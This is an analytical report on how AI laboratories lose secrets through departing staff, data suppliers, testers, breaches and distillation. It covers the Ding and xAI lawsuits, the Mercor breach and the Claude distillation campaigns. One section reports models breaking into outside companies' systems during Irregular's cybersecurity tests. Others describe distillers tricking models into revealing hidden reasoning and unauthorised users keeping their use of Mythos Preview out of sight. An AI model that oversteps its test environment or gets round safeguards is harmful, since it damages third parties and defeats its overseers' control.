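Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to study job moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. AI hiring became more concentrated. Among companies that hired AI workers from other companies, the top tenth received 56% of those workers in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But the companies at the centre of the hiring network kept changing. In the United States, about 73% of the most central tenth were still in that tenth a year later, compared with about 90% for other kinds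 of work.

A company that leads in talent one year therefore has a fair chance of losing that position soon. The study does not show whether the company also loses its secrets, because it counts moves and not what people did after them. It also includes only moves between companies with headquarters in the same region, so it leaves out engineers who go from an American laboratory to a Chinese one, the case that most worries governments.

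Staff leave the leading laboratories often enough to endanger secrets that many of them know. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years and OpenAI 67%, which means they lost about 11% and 18% a year. A more cautious assumption is that each person who knows a secret has a 5% chance per year of moving to a competitor. If *N* people know it, the average wait for the first such move is then 12 / (0.05 × *N*) months.

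| People who know the secret | Average wait for the first move to a competitor | Chance that nobody has moved within seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.2 months | Under 1% |
| 50 | 4.8 months | 23% |
| 10 | 24 months | 75% |

On these assumptions, cutting the number of people who know a secret from 200 to 10 would delay departures far more than an 8% fall in mobility, which would lengthen each wait by only about 9%. The calculation treats departures as independent, but people often leave in groups. A move also doesn't necessarily expose the secret, because the leaver may keep quiet or the new employer may not need it.

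Whole groups have left to start competitors. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) includes xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and the French company Mistral, along with Anthropic, in its account of how personnel shaped the industry. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023 and released its first model that September. Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023 with people from several leading laboratories, and it announced its Grok chatbot in November. Experienced people with enough money can evidently build a respectable model in well under a year. Neither company's first model matched GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, so the founders' knowledge got them only close to the frontier.

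Competition to hire AI researchers in 2025 gives some idea of how much companies value this knowledge. According to *AI Spillover is Different*, Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million. Meta would have had little reason to pay so much if it could learn the same things from papers and products. However, the packages also reflect the value of the researchers' future work and the harm their departure would do to a competitor. In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division, which *AI Spillover is Different* takes as a sign that hiring top researchers does not by itself make an organisation capable.

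No published study measures how long a training method takes to pass from one AI laboratory to another, or how much time a new recruit saves. The best-known figure, about two weeks for Anthropic to match OpenAI's reasoning method, is hearsay. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that anyone took the method from OpenAI to Anthropic, because Anthropic may already have been working on the same idea.

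### What the courts have required

Two recent American disputes show how far the law can help a company whose employee leaves with its files.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded an AI company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

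According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described the chips, machines and software in the data centres where Google trains large models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) adds that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft.

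In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove theft, prosecutors had to show that he took information he knew to be proprietary, intending it to benefit someone other than Google and knowing that Google would be harmed. Espionage also required proof that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of that proof and upheld the theft counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

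That description should worry Google more than reassure it, because Ding collected files for almost a year. The police arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the first upload. For a technology with a seven-month lead, that arrest would have come about 15 months too late. The jury did not have to decide whether anyone had built anything with the files.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on his company, on the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, and on three related entities. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions may make other investors more careful about whom they fund, but they can't recover stolen documents.

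The second dispute began in August 2025, when xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had copied its entire source code to a personal cloud account around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. Within a week or so, the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and account passwords for examination (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). It also barred him from working on generative AI at a competitor, and from discussing the subject with OpenAI's staff, until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Because there was evidence about files, xAI got something close to a temporary non-compete, even though California does not enforce non-competes.

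xAI had much less success against OpenAI itself. It pointed out that eight of its employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time and alleged that at least two of them had taken confidential material. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by a law firm, explains that some American states accept an "inevitable disclosure" argument: a person in a very similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. California rejects it, partly because it would bring non-competes back under another name. There, xAI had to allege facts showing that OpenAI had acquired or used the secrets or had encouraged the theft.

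Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, finding that the complaint described what the employees had done before they joined OpenAI but no misconduct by OpenAI. xAI revised its complaint to argue that OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects were an attempt to get xAI's secrets. In June the judge dismissed the revised complaint without permission to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that such questions are routine in hiring, and that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about their work.

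The order against Li also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. Since he never started work there, xAI could hardly claim that OpenAI had used anything he took. xAI won no damages from OpenAI, but keeping Li away from a competitor protected its secrets better than damages would have.

Beck Reed Riden doubt that xAI could have proved use anyway, because nobody can trace a particular ability of an AI model back to a particular stolen file. They are right about the finished model, but OpenAI's records may be a better place to look. They would show which code its engineers used to train a model, even if the engineers don't understand how the model works. But a plaintiff usually gets to see those records only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

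Courts sometimes accept indirect evidence of copying. In 2019 the self-driving car company WeRide obtained an order against a competitor that had demonstrated advanced driving skills ten weeks after one of WeRide's employees left. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently so fast. The competitor had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. This argument is harder to make about AI models because leading laboratories often match each other within months without theft.

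Neither dispute gives a company a remedy against a skilled engineer who leaves without taking files. Guarding files alone is not enough either. In October 2026, Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reported that prosecutors had accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met.

### Vetting foreign staff

Governments worry most about employees who might take secrets to another country. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if both people are in the same office. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that defence companies, chipmakers and universities have worked with this "deemed export" rule for decades. They write plans setting out who may see what, and they screen and train the people involved.

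Just Security proposes that AI companies vet employees according to the harm each could do. Most would need little more than a check of their immigration status and of government lists. Those who test unreleased models to see whether they can help with weapons or hacking would answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and money. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face something closer to a government security clearance, with continuing checks.

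The law complicates vetting and hiring. When an employer in California uses an outside firm to investigate a candidate, it must disclose what the inquiry covers, and the candidate can ask for a copy of the report. A suspected spy could therefore see what the investigators found. If a job involves controlled technology, the company may also need a licence for each foreign employee, and must keep that person away from the work while it waits for the licence. Existing exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries but not China.

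Barring all foreigners from frontier models at American laboratories would be simpler, but it would shut out many leading researchers. Officials reportedly considered it before the industry objected. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 had been born or educated abroad. It also reports that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Many of them now work for American institutions, and China is the main country trying to recruit them.

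Excluding researchers would also cause the leak it was meant to prevent, because they would take their skills to other employers. This happened in the United States with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. After five years under partial house arrest, he went to China, where he led the development of its first ballistic missiles.

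Ding's case suggests that vetting at the time of hiring is not enough. He had worked at Google for three years before he began to copy files, and he did so while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. Continuing checks might have picked up the second job. Better monitoring of uploads might have caught the copying, and would also work against thieves who are American citizens, but neither measure would have allowed Google to find out what he remembered.

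### What would settle the question

Companies founded or joined by people who left leading laboratories have also needed time, money and compute, which suggests that staff mobility alone doesn't defeat control. But a company's richest competitors already have the money and compute, so they may need only the few missing facts that a recruit remembers. A criminal gang that recruited the same person would lack the money and compute to use those facts.

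To decide how much secrecy is worthwhile, a company needs to know how much time a recruit typically saves a rich competitor, but nobody knows whether it is two weeks or a year. To find out, several laboratories could give a trusted outsider confidential records of when they first tried each of, say, 30 training methods. The outsider could then compare laboratories that had hired someone from the team that invented a method with laboratories that had not. The outsider would also need to know when each laboratory began related work, because a company that is already close to a method has the most reason to hire people who know it.

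Differences in the law provide another way to test whether methods spread mainly through departing staff. If people who leave DeepMind in Britain must wait a year before joining a competitor, while those who leave in California can start the next day, methods known mainly in London should reach other companies later than methods known mainly in California. If both arrive at the same time, departing staff are not the main route.

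## What data suppliers, contractors and shared datasets give away

A company can also lose knowledge through people it has never employed. AI laboratories buy data, testing and computing from outside firms. Most of these firms have to know something about a laboratory's model to do their work, and many also work for its competitors.

### Who supplies a frontier laboratory

Training usually starts with large collections of public text. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, regularly copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. It learns almost nothing about its users, because they don't have to say why they want the text. Everyone can get the same pages, so a laboratory can gain an advantage only by selecting and cleaning them better.

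Web pages contain few examples of an expert working through a hard problem from start to finish, so laboratories pay specialists to write them. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* names Mercor, Surge AI and Turing among the firms that organise this work. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals. Scale AI, an older firm, began by hiring people in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling. According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, it and most of Mercor's other competitors now look for experts too. Verdict reported in 2025 that a single piece of expert work can cost up to $100.

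The expert may write a question with a good answer, or compare two of the model's answers and explain which is better. Experts also commonly write marking schemes, which list what a good answer must contain. Laboratories use these schemes in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the weights change to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

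Models trained by reinforcement learning also need an environment to practise in. Palazzolo describes in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* how Anthropic and OpenAI train models on fake copies of apps. A firm that builds a copy of an accounting program knows that its customer wants a model that can do accounts. If the customer sends back results, the firm also knows where the model fails.

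Testers see more, because they use the model itself, often before its release. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can hack. By September 2025, OpenAI had cited Irregular's evaluations in documents on four models, and Anthropic had used Irregular's scoring framework to judge Claude 4. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Irregular's role in developing several leading models allowed it to "see around corners".

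Laboratories that don't own enough data centres rent them. Anthropic, for example, uses computers belonging to Amazon and Google, which both make competing models. A cloud host can see how much computing a customer uses and when. It also stores the customer's model weights, although contracts and encryption limit what its staff can read. A chip maker learns less, but the size and delivery date of a large order give it a fair idea of how big the customer's next training run could be.

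| Supplier | What it can learn about the laboratory | Does it serve rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text collections | Almost nothing | Yes, anyone can download them |
| Firms that hire experts | Subjects, examples and marking schemes | Usually |
| Makers of practice tasks | Jobs the model should do, and sometimes where it fails | Often |
| Testers | Abilities and weaknesses of unreleased models | Often |
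| Cloud hosts | Amount and timing of computing; they also house the weights | Yes, and some are rivals themselves |
| Chip makers | Size and timing of chip orders | Usually |

### What an order for data reveals

Suppose a laboratory orders 8,000 problems about finding and repairing flaws in the software that runs water pumps, each with a marking scheme. The supplier now knows that the laboratory wants a model with this skill, roughly how many examples it thinks it needs, and what it counts as a good answer. If the laboratory then orders 20,000 more problems, all about one type of flaw, the supplier can guess which part of the first batch was useful.

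This knowledge is especially valuable because it comes early. A rival that hears of the project during development can start long before the launch, which shortens the laboratory's lead. The rival won't yet know whether the training works, but an order from a respected competitor is some evidence that it might.

Some of this information is public, because suppliers have to advertise for experts. TechCrunch found a Mercor advertisement for a start-up's technical head or co-founder who could "authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". Anyone who read it could infer that somebody wanted to test or train models on real commercial software. Kannegieter also mentions an OpenAI-led initiative to hire former investment bankers to train models, so OpenAI almost certainly wanted models that could do investment banking work.

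Laboratories took this risk seriously in June 2025, when Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale also worked for Google and OpenAI, and Verdict relays a Reuters report that AI developers feared Meta would learn their strategies from the data they had shared with Scale. Fortune (2025) reported that Google planned to leave and that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale. OpenAI gave a different reason, saying it had decided over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more expertise than Scale could offer. A week earlier, however, its finance chief had indicated that OpenAI would keep working with Scale.

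OpenAI's reason may be true, since other laboratories were also moving from simple labelling to expert work. But some of Scale's competitors saw a sudden rise in interest from developers looking for "neutral" suppliers, according to *OpenAI drops Scale AI as a data provider following Meta deal*. A neutral supplier in this sense doesn't belong to a rival, but it may still work for all of them, so a thief who breaks into it may find material from several laboratories.

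### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had inserted code into the library that collected login details from computers that installed it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the tampering to 24 March and says the two affected versions were online for about 40 minutes.

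That was long enough to affect Mercor. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes.

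According to the gang and court filings cited in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the stolen data included about three terabytes of recorded video interviews and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleged that the breach had put more than 40,000 people at risk of fraud.

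It is much less clear what the thieves learned about AI training. The Next Web, drawing on a Wired report, wrote that the breach may have exposed how laboratories choose their data, how they tell people to label it, and what they plan to train for. Nolan said that reports of leaked customer datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed. In its account of the completed investigation, Mercor (2026) said that the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. Mercor has an obvious interest in saying this, but the explanation makes sense, because a breach of its systems wouldn't expose data it never stored.

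Kannegieter reports that the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, and that the buyer would not get exclusive use of it. Mercor pays its contractors over $1.5 million a day, so the asking price was less than they earn in 16 hours. If the data included the results of even a few large projects, it was a bargain for a competitor willing to buy stolen data. But thieves can sell at a low price because they paid nothing for the data, and the price may also mean that buyers doubted it contained much useful training data.

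Mercor's customers responded to the breach in different ways. Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days and later ended it after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. In June Mercor said that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it over the previous few months, which can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier laboratory. By July it was telling investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of the previous October. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers.

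Mercor had privately told each customer what the investigation found about that customer's data, so those that stayed knew more than the public does. Their decision to stay suggests that the damage was tolerable. It may also mean that they had no good replacement, since the other large suppliers also serve several laboratories and may be no harder to break into.

### Strangers using Claude Mythos Preview

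The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview began on 7 April, two weeks after the tampering with LiteLLM. Bloomberg reported it on 21 April, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member of the online forum worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group got in partly through that person's access.

*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) says the forum looks for unreleased AI models. The group reportedly used Mythos Preview regularly but not for hacking. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that its members stuck to simple tasks such as making websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

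*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained in the Mercor breach, also helped the group. If this is right, 40 minutes of tampering with a free program helped the group use one of the most closely guarded AI models in the world. Mercor's claim of a "very limited" impact could still be true, because a small piece of information can be enough for someone who already has a contractor's access.

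Anthropic has confirmed less than this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* quotes the company's statement of 22 April, which said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The company said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. It did not name the vendor or mention Mercor.

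Anthropic could cut off this access once it learned of it, but the group was reportedly still using the model on 23 April, 16 days after it started. By then, Mozilla had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox web browser. A hostile intelligence agency with the same access could have found many flaws in other people's software before losing that access, and would still have known about them afterwards.

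David Lindner, a security executive at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access through the companies Anthropic had approved. A rough calculation supports this. If 5,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it improperly, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. With 500 people, the chance falls to 39%. Lindner also said that China must already have got in, but he was guessing, and his only evidence was how easily the forum had done it.

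Anthropic could let fewer people at its contractors use an unreleased model, and monitor what they do with it. It could do much less about free software such as LiteLLM. A company can question a supplier about security before signing a contract, but the supplier's programmers install free software written by people who are not party to the contract.

### One testing firm for three laboratories

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the tests involved Irregular and that the laboratories blamed a "misconfiguration". The Next Web (2026) reported in August that, by the laboratories' account, Irregular had left the test environment connected to the public internet. Anthropic's models had entered three companies'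 systems, in incidents going back to April. Irregular replied that the models had not escaped from a secure environment or done anything sophisticated, and that it had no open issues left.

These incidents matter because three competitors depended on the same firm, which The Next Web called a "single point of failure". A thief who got into such a firm might learn what several unreleased models can do and how to get round their safeguards. That knowledge would be more useful to an attacker than most training data. Nobody reported that a rival had learned a laboratory's secrets through these incidents.

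Laboratories would not obviously be safer using separate testing firms than sharing one. Suppose each firm has a 2% chance per year of a serious leak. If three laboratories each use a different firm, the chance that at least one laboratory is affected in a given year is about 6%. If they share a firm, the chance is 2%, but a leak would affect all three. A shared firm may also be better at its job, because it has seen more models and can afford better security, though it would be a more attractive target.

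A government that wants to prevent any leak might prefer one very well-defended tester, while a government that wants some laboratory to keep its lead after a leak would prefer several testers. A company's choice depends on whom it fears. If a leak exposes both the company and a competitor that uses the same tester, their relative positions stay much as they were, but this doesn't help a company that mainly fears a criminal gang.

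### Datasets that stayed in circulation

Mercor's customers shared data under contract and expected it to stay confidential. Researchers have often published datasets for anyone to use, and some later wanted to withdraw them. Microsoft tried to withdraw MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, which it had gathered from the web to help researchers develop face recognition. Face recognition is dual-use because the same program can unlock a phone or identify a dissident in a crowd.

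Microsoft withdrew the dataset in April 2019, within days of critical reports about it. When a journalist asked about it that June, the company's only explanation was that "the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC, Duke University's video dataset of people walking across its campus, disappeared from the university's website the same year.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), looked at what happened next. They found 1,404 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or a dataset derived from it, and read 276 of them, of which 179 had used the data. They also read 275 of the 1,393 papers that cited DukeMTMC, and found that 114 of the 275 had used the data. They then searched the internet for remaining copies.

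| Found after the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Places still offering the original | 2 | None |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None |
| Uses in papers published in 2020, in a one-fifth sample | 54 | 73 |

If the samples are typical, papers published in 2020 used the first dataset about 270 times and the second about 365 times. These are probably underestimates, because Peng and colleagues could not find every derived version, and most companies don't publish papers about what they use. In the blog post *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers using the Duke data that were published after its removal, many at leading conferences.

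After its creators removed their copy, nobody seemed to be offering the original DukeMTMC dataset any more, yet researchers used the data more often than they used MS-Celeb-1M. They mostly used more convenient versions that other people had made before the removal, such as one that cropped the videos into pictures of single people.

Respectable institutions also kept data in circulation. A research group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a competition in 2019, according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020). Microsoft had never plainly told people to stop using the photographs, so the group may have seen no reason to avoid them.

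Licences gave Microsoft little more control. Its terms allowed only non-commercial research and forbade passing the data on. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on the data. Only three repeated the restriction, and the other 18 had licences that permitted commercial use. Many developers seem to assume that a restriction on data doesn't apply to models trained on it. A company that accepts this can get most of the benefit of the photographs by using such a model, without downloading any of them. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) points out that creators can't enforce research-only terms even on the data itself once other people have copies.

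Withdrawal may eventually have had some effect. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. The comparison with the earlier count of 21 is rough, because the two studies may have searched differently. The data was also more than six years old by then, and some developers had probably moved on to newer collections. A decline for that reason would not mean that the dataset's creator had regained control of it.

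A company that loses confidential training data would have even more trouble tracing its use. Peng and colleagues could trace the face datasets because researchers cited them openly, whereas someone who trains a model on stolen data has a strong reason to hide it.

### Why laboratories keep using suppliers

A laboratory can stop suppliers from leaking by doing the work in-house, but this is slow and expensive. It may need 300 radiologists for six weeks and then 200 tax lawyers for a month. It would have to find, vet and pay them, then give them other work or let them go. Mercor has nearly five million registered experts and can move them from one customer to another. It pays its contractors $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. A laboratory that built its own version would also have to pay specialists while they waited for work.

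Meta's experience suggests that using existing staff isn't an easy alternative. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, June 2026) reported that the company had drafted some of its best engineers to label data. The 6,500-person unit was in open revolt, and even the chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

To train its models, Meta had also begun in April to record its employees' work in detail. It paused the programme after the data became visible to people throughout the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). Bringing data in-house keeps it away from suppliers, but a company's own staff may still see it and later leave for a competitor.

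Contracts can reduce these leaks at a lower cost. A laboratory can pay for exclusive rights, which bar the supplier from selling the same examples to anyone else. It can also divide a project among several suppliers, or disguise its plans by ordering some data it doesn't need. The most useful measure may be to make contractors work on the laboratory's own platform, which apparently limited the damage at Mercor. Contractors can still remember what they saw, but a thief who breaks into the supplier's systems won't find the finished work there.

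Exclusive rights cover the examples a supplier makes, but not what it learns by making them. A firm that has found a reliable way to mark legal arguments for one laboratory will probably use it for the next customer, and the first customer can't easily object, since it benefited from what the firm had learned on earlier jobs. Suppliers therefore tend to spread general methods, such as how to write a marking scheme or recruit good experts, to all their customers. Through this spillover, companies that did not pay for the original work get a better way to train a model, but they still have to do the training.

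Such methods are also available outside the United States. Kannegieter notes that China has its own firms that make specialised datasets, including Datatang, Dataocean AI and branches of larger companies. Chinese laboratories could also pay their own doctors and engineers to write problems, so denying them the data of Mercor's customers would delay them and raise their costs but wouldn't stop them.

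### What this route can carry

Data suppliers can pass on a laboratory's aims, examples and standards for a good answer. A rich competitor might save weeks or months with these, especially if it learns early which subjects to work on. But it must already have a good model, and the compute and engineers to train it. It also has to find out by experiment how much of each kind of data to use. A stolen collection of examples won't include the improvements that the original laboratory makes to its next order of data.

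A contractor's access to a finished model would be far more useful to a criminal gang than 10,000 marked problems in software security. The gang could do almost nothing with the problems because it has no frontier model to train on them, but it could use the finished model without compute or know-how. A rival laboratory with the same access would learn how good the model is and might train its own on the model's answers, but it would not learn how the developer made it. A company should therefore worry more about its contractors' logins if it mainly fears misuse, and guard the orders it places with data suppliers if it mainly fears competitors.

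Data suppliers don't normally hold the model's weights, so they are less dangerous in one respect than the subcontractors who made parts for gas centrifuges, who had some of the technology in their workshops. The cloud host, however, has the weights on its machines. A developer that doesn't trust its host has to rely on encryption or build its own data centres, and even then it will still buy the chips from another company.

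## What outsiders can learn from a product and its outputs

A rival can learn a good deal about a technology without hiring or bribing anyone who worked on it. The developer's announcements may hint at how it works, and customers can study what it does. Unlike most products, an AI model also produces answers that are good material for training another model.

### Rebuilding from hints

In late 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 easily won CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. The company did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small team of academics published RoseTTAFold, a similar program they had built in the meantime.

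As Epoch AI explains, the academics already knew the outline of AlphaFold 2. It compared a protein with related ones from other organisms and used a single neural network to predict the protein's three-dimensional shape directly. The network used attention, a technique for relating distant parts of the input to each other, and it handled shapes so that rotating the protein would rotate the prediction in the same way. DeepMind had not yet disclosed how it connected these parts, how it measured the network's errors in training, or which other training techniques mattered, so the academics had to work these out themselves.

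RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Its training run used 64 chips for four weeks, or about half the computing that Epoch AI estimates for AlphaFold 2. If each chip cost $2.50 an hour to rent, the run would have cost about $110,000, not counting salaries or failed experiments. By withholding the details, DeepMind stayed ahead in accuracy, but a well-informed university group reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months.

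OpenAI also withheld the details of its method when it announced o1 in September 2024. It disclosed that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and that more training and more thinking time both improved the results. It hid the reasoning itself from users. Competitors had to work out for themselves which problems to train on, how to score the attempts, and how to run such training at scale.

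Four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned about as well. The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million comes from a report on an earlier DeepSeek model and leaves out the research behind that model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, cites this as evidence that a lab can start from scratch, although the method was less efficient and the result slightly odd. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports in his newsletter Interconnects (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, 2026) that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing their hidden reasoning. If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek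 built R1 partly through distillation as well as through reconstruction.

The RoseTTAFold team had years of experience with protein shapes, and DeepSeek already had a strong model. The same hints would have been little help to a group with neither.

### From answers to a new model

To distil a stronger model, called the teacher, a rival first collects prompts, the questions and tasks it will give the teacher. In *How distillation is used today* (published as natolambert, August 2026), Lambert estimates that a typical collection has around a million prompts and thinks finding good ones is often the hardest part. The most useful prompts come with a working environment, such as a program with a bug, where the new model can practise later.

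The rival then gathers the teacher model's answers. It wants the reasoning too, because a student model trained only on final answers learns little about how to solve the problems. Leading American companies now hide or summarise the reasoning, so distillers try to trick the model into writing it out in full.

Next, engineers train the student on the collected text. The student predicts each successive word of the teacher's answer, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the word the teacher used more likely. The student learns the teacher's habits along with its methods, which is why some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude in replies to users.

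The last stage is reinforcement learning. The teacher can help grade the student's attempts, but it can't generate them, because the student has to learn from its own successes and mistakes. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing in this stage, and the rival has to supply it.

Engineers originally used "distillation" for a more exact method, from 2015, in which a student model learned the probability that a teacher model gave to every possible answer, say 90% for "Paris" and 4% for "Lyon". Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities for outsiders to do this, so outsiders have to use the models' text instead.

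Distillation is common and generally legal. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and academics have openly distilled models built by others. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and the current dispute is about companies that ignore those terms on a huge scale.

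### The campaigns against Claude

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a keen customer might easily reach. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

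Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller with its prompts and accounts ready can therefore start collecting answers from a new model almost at once, though it still needs time to train its own model on them.

By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had found further campaigns, most of them much larger.

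| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

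Some companies no longer needed to write all their own prompts because they could use other people's. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax had set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently so that it could keep the exchanges. A company that buys records of conversations with Claude may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms, so it may not be breaking any contract.

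Alibaba and Zhipu also used Claude as a research assistant. Alibaba had it help build practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Zhipu had it write tasks and judge other models' answers. A few hundred good suggestions about training could be more useful than a million ordinary answers, so the number of exchanges doesn't measure the value of this help.

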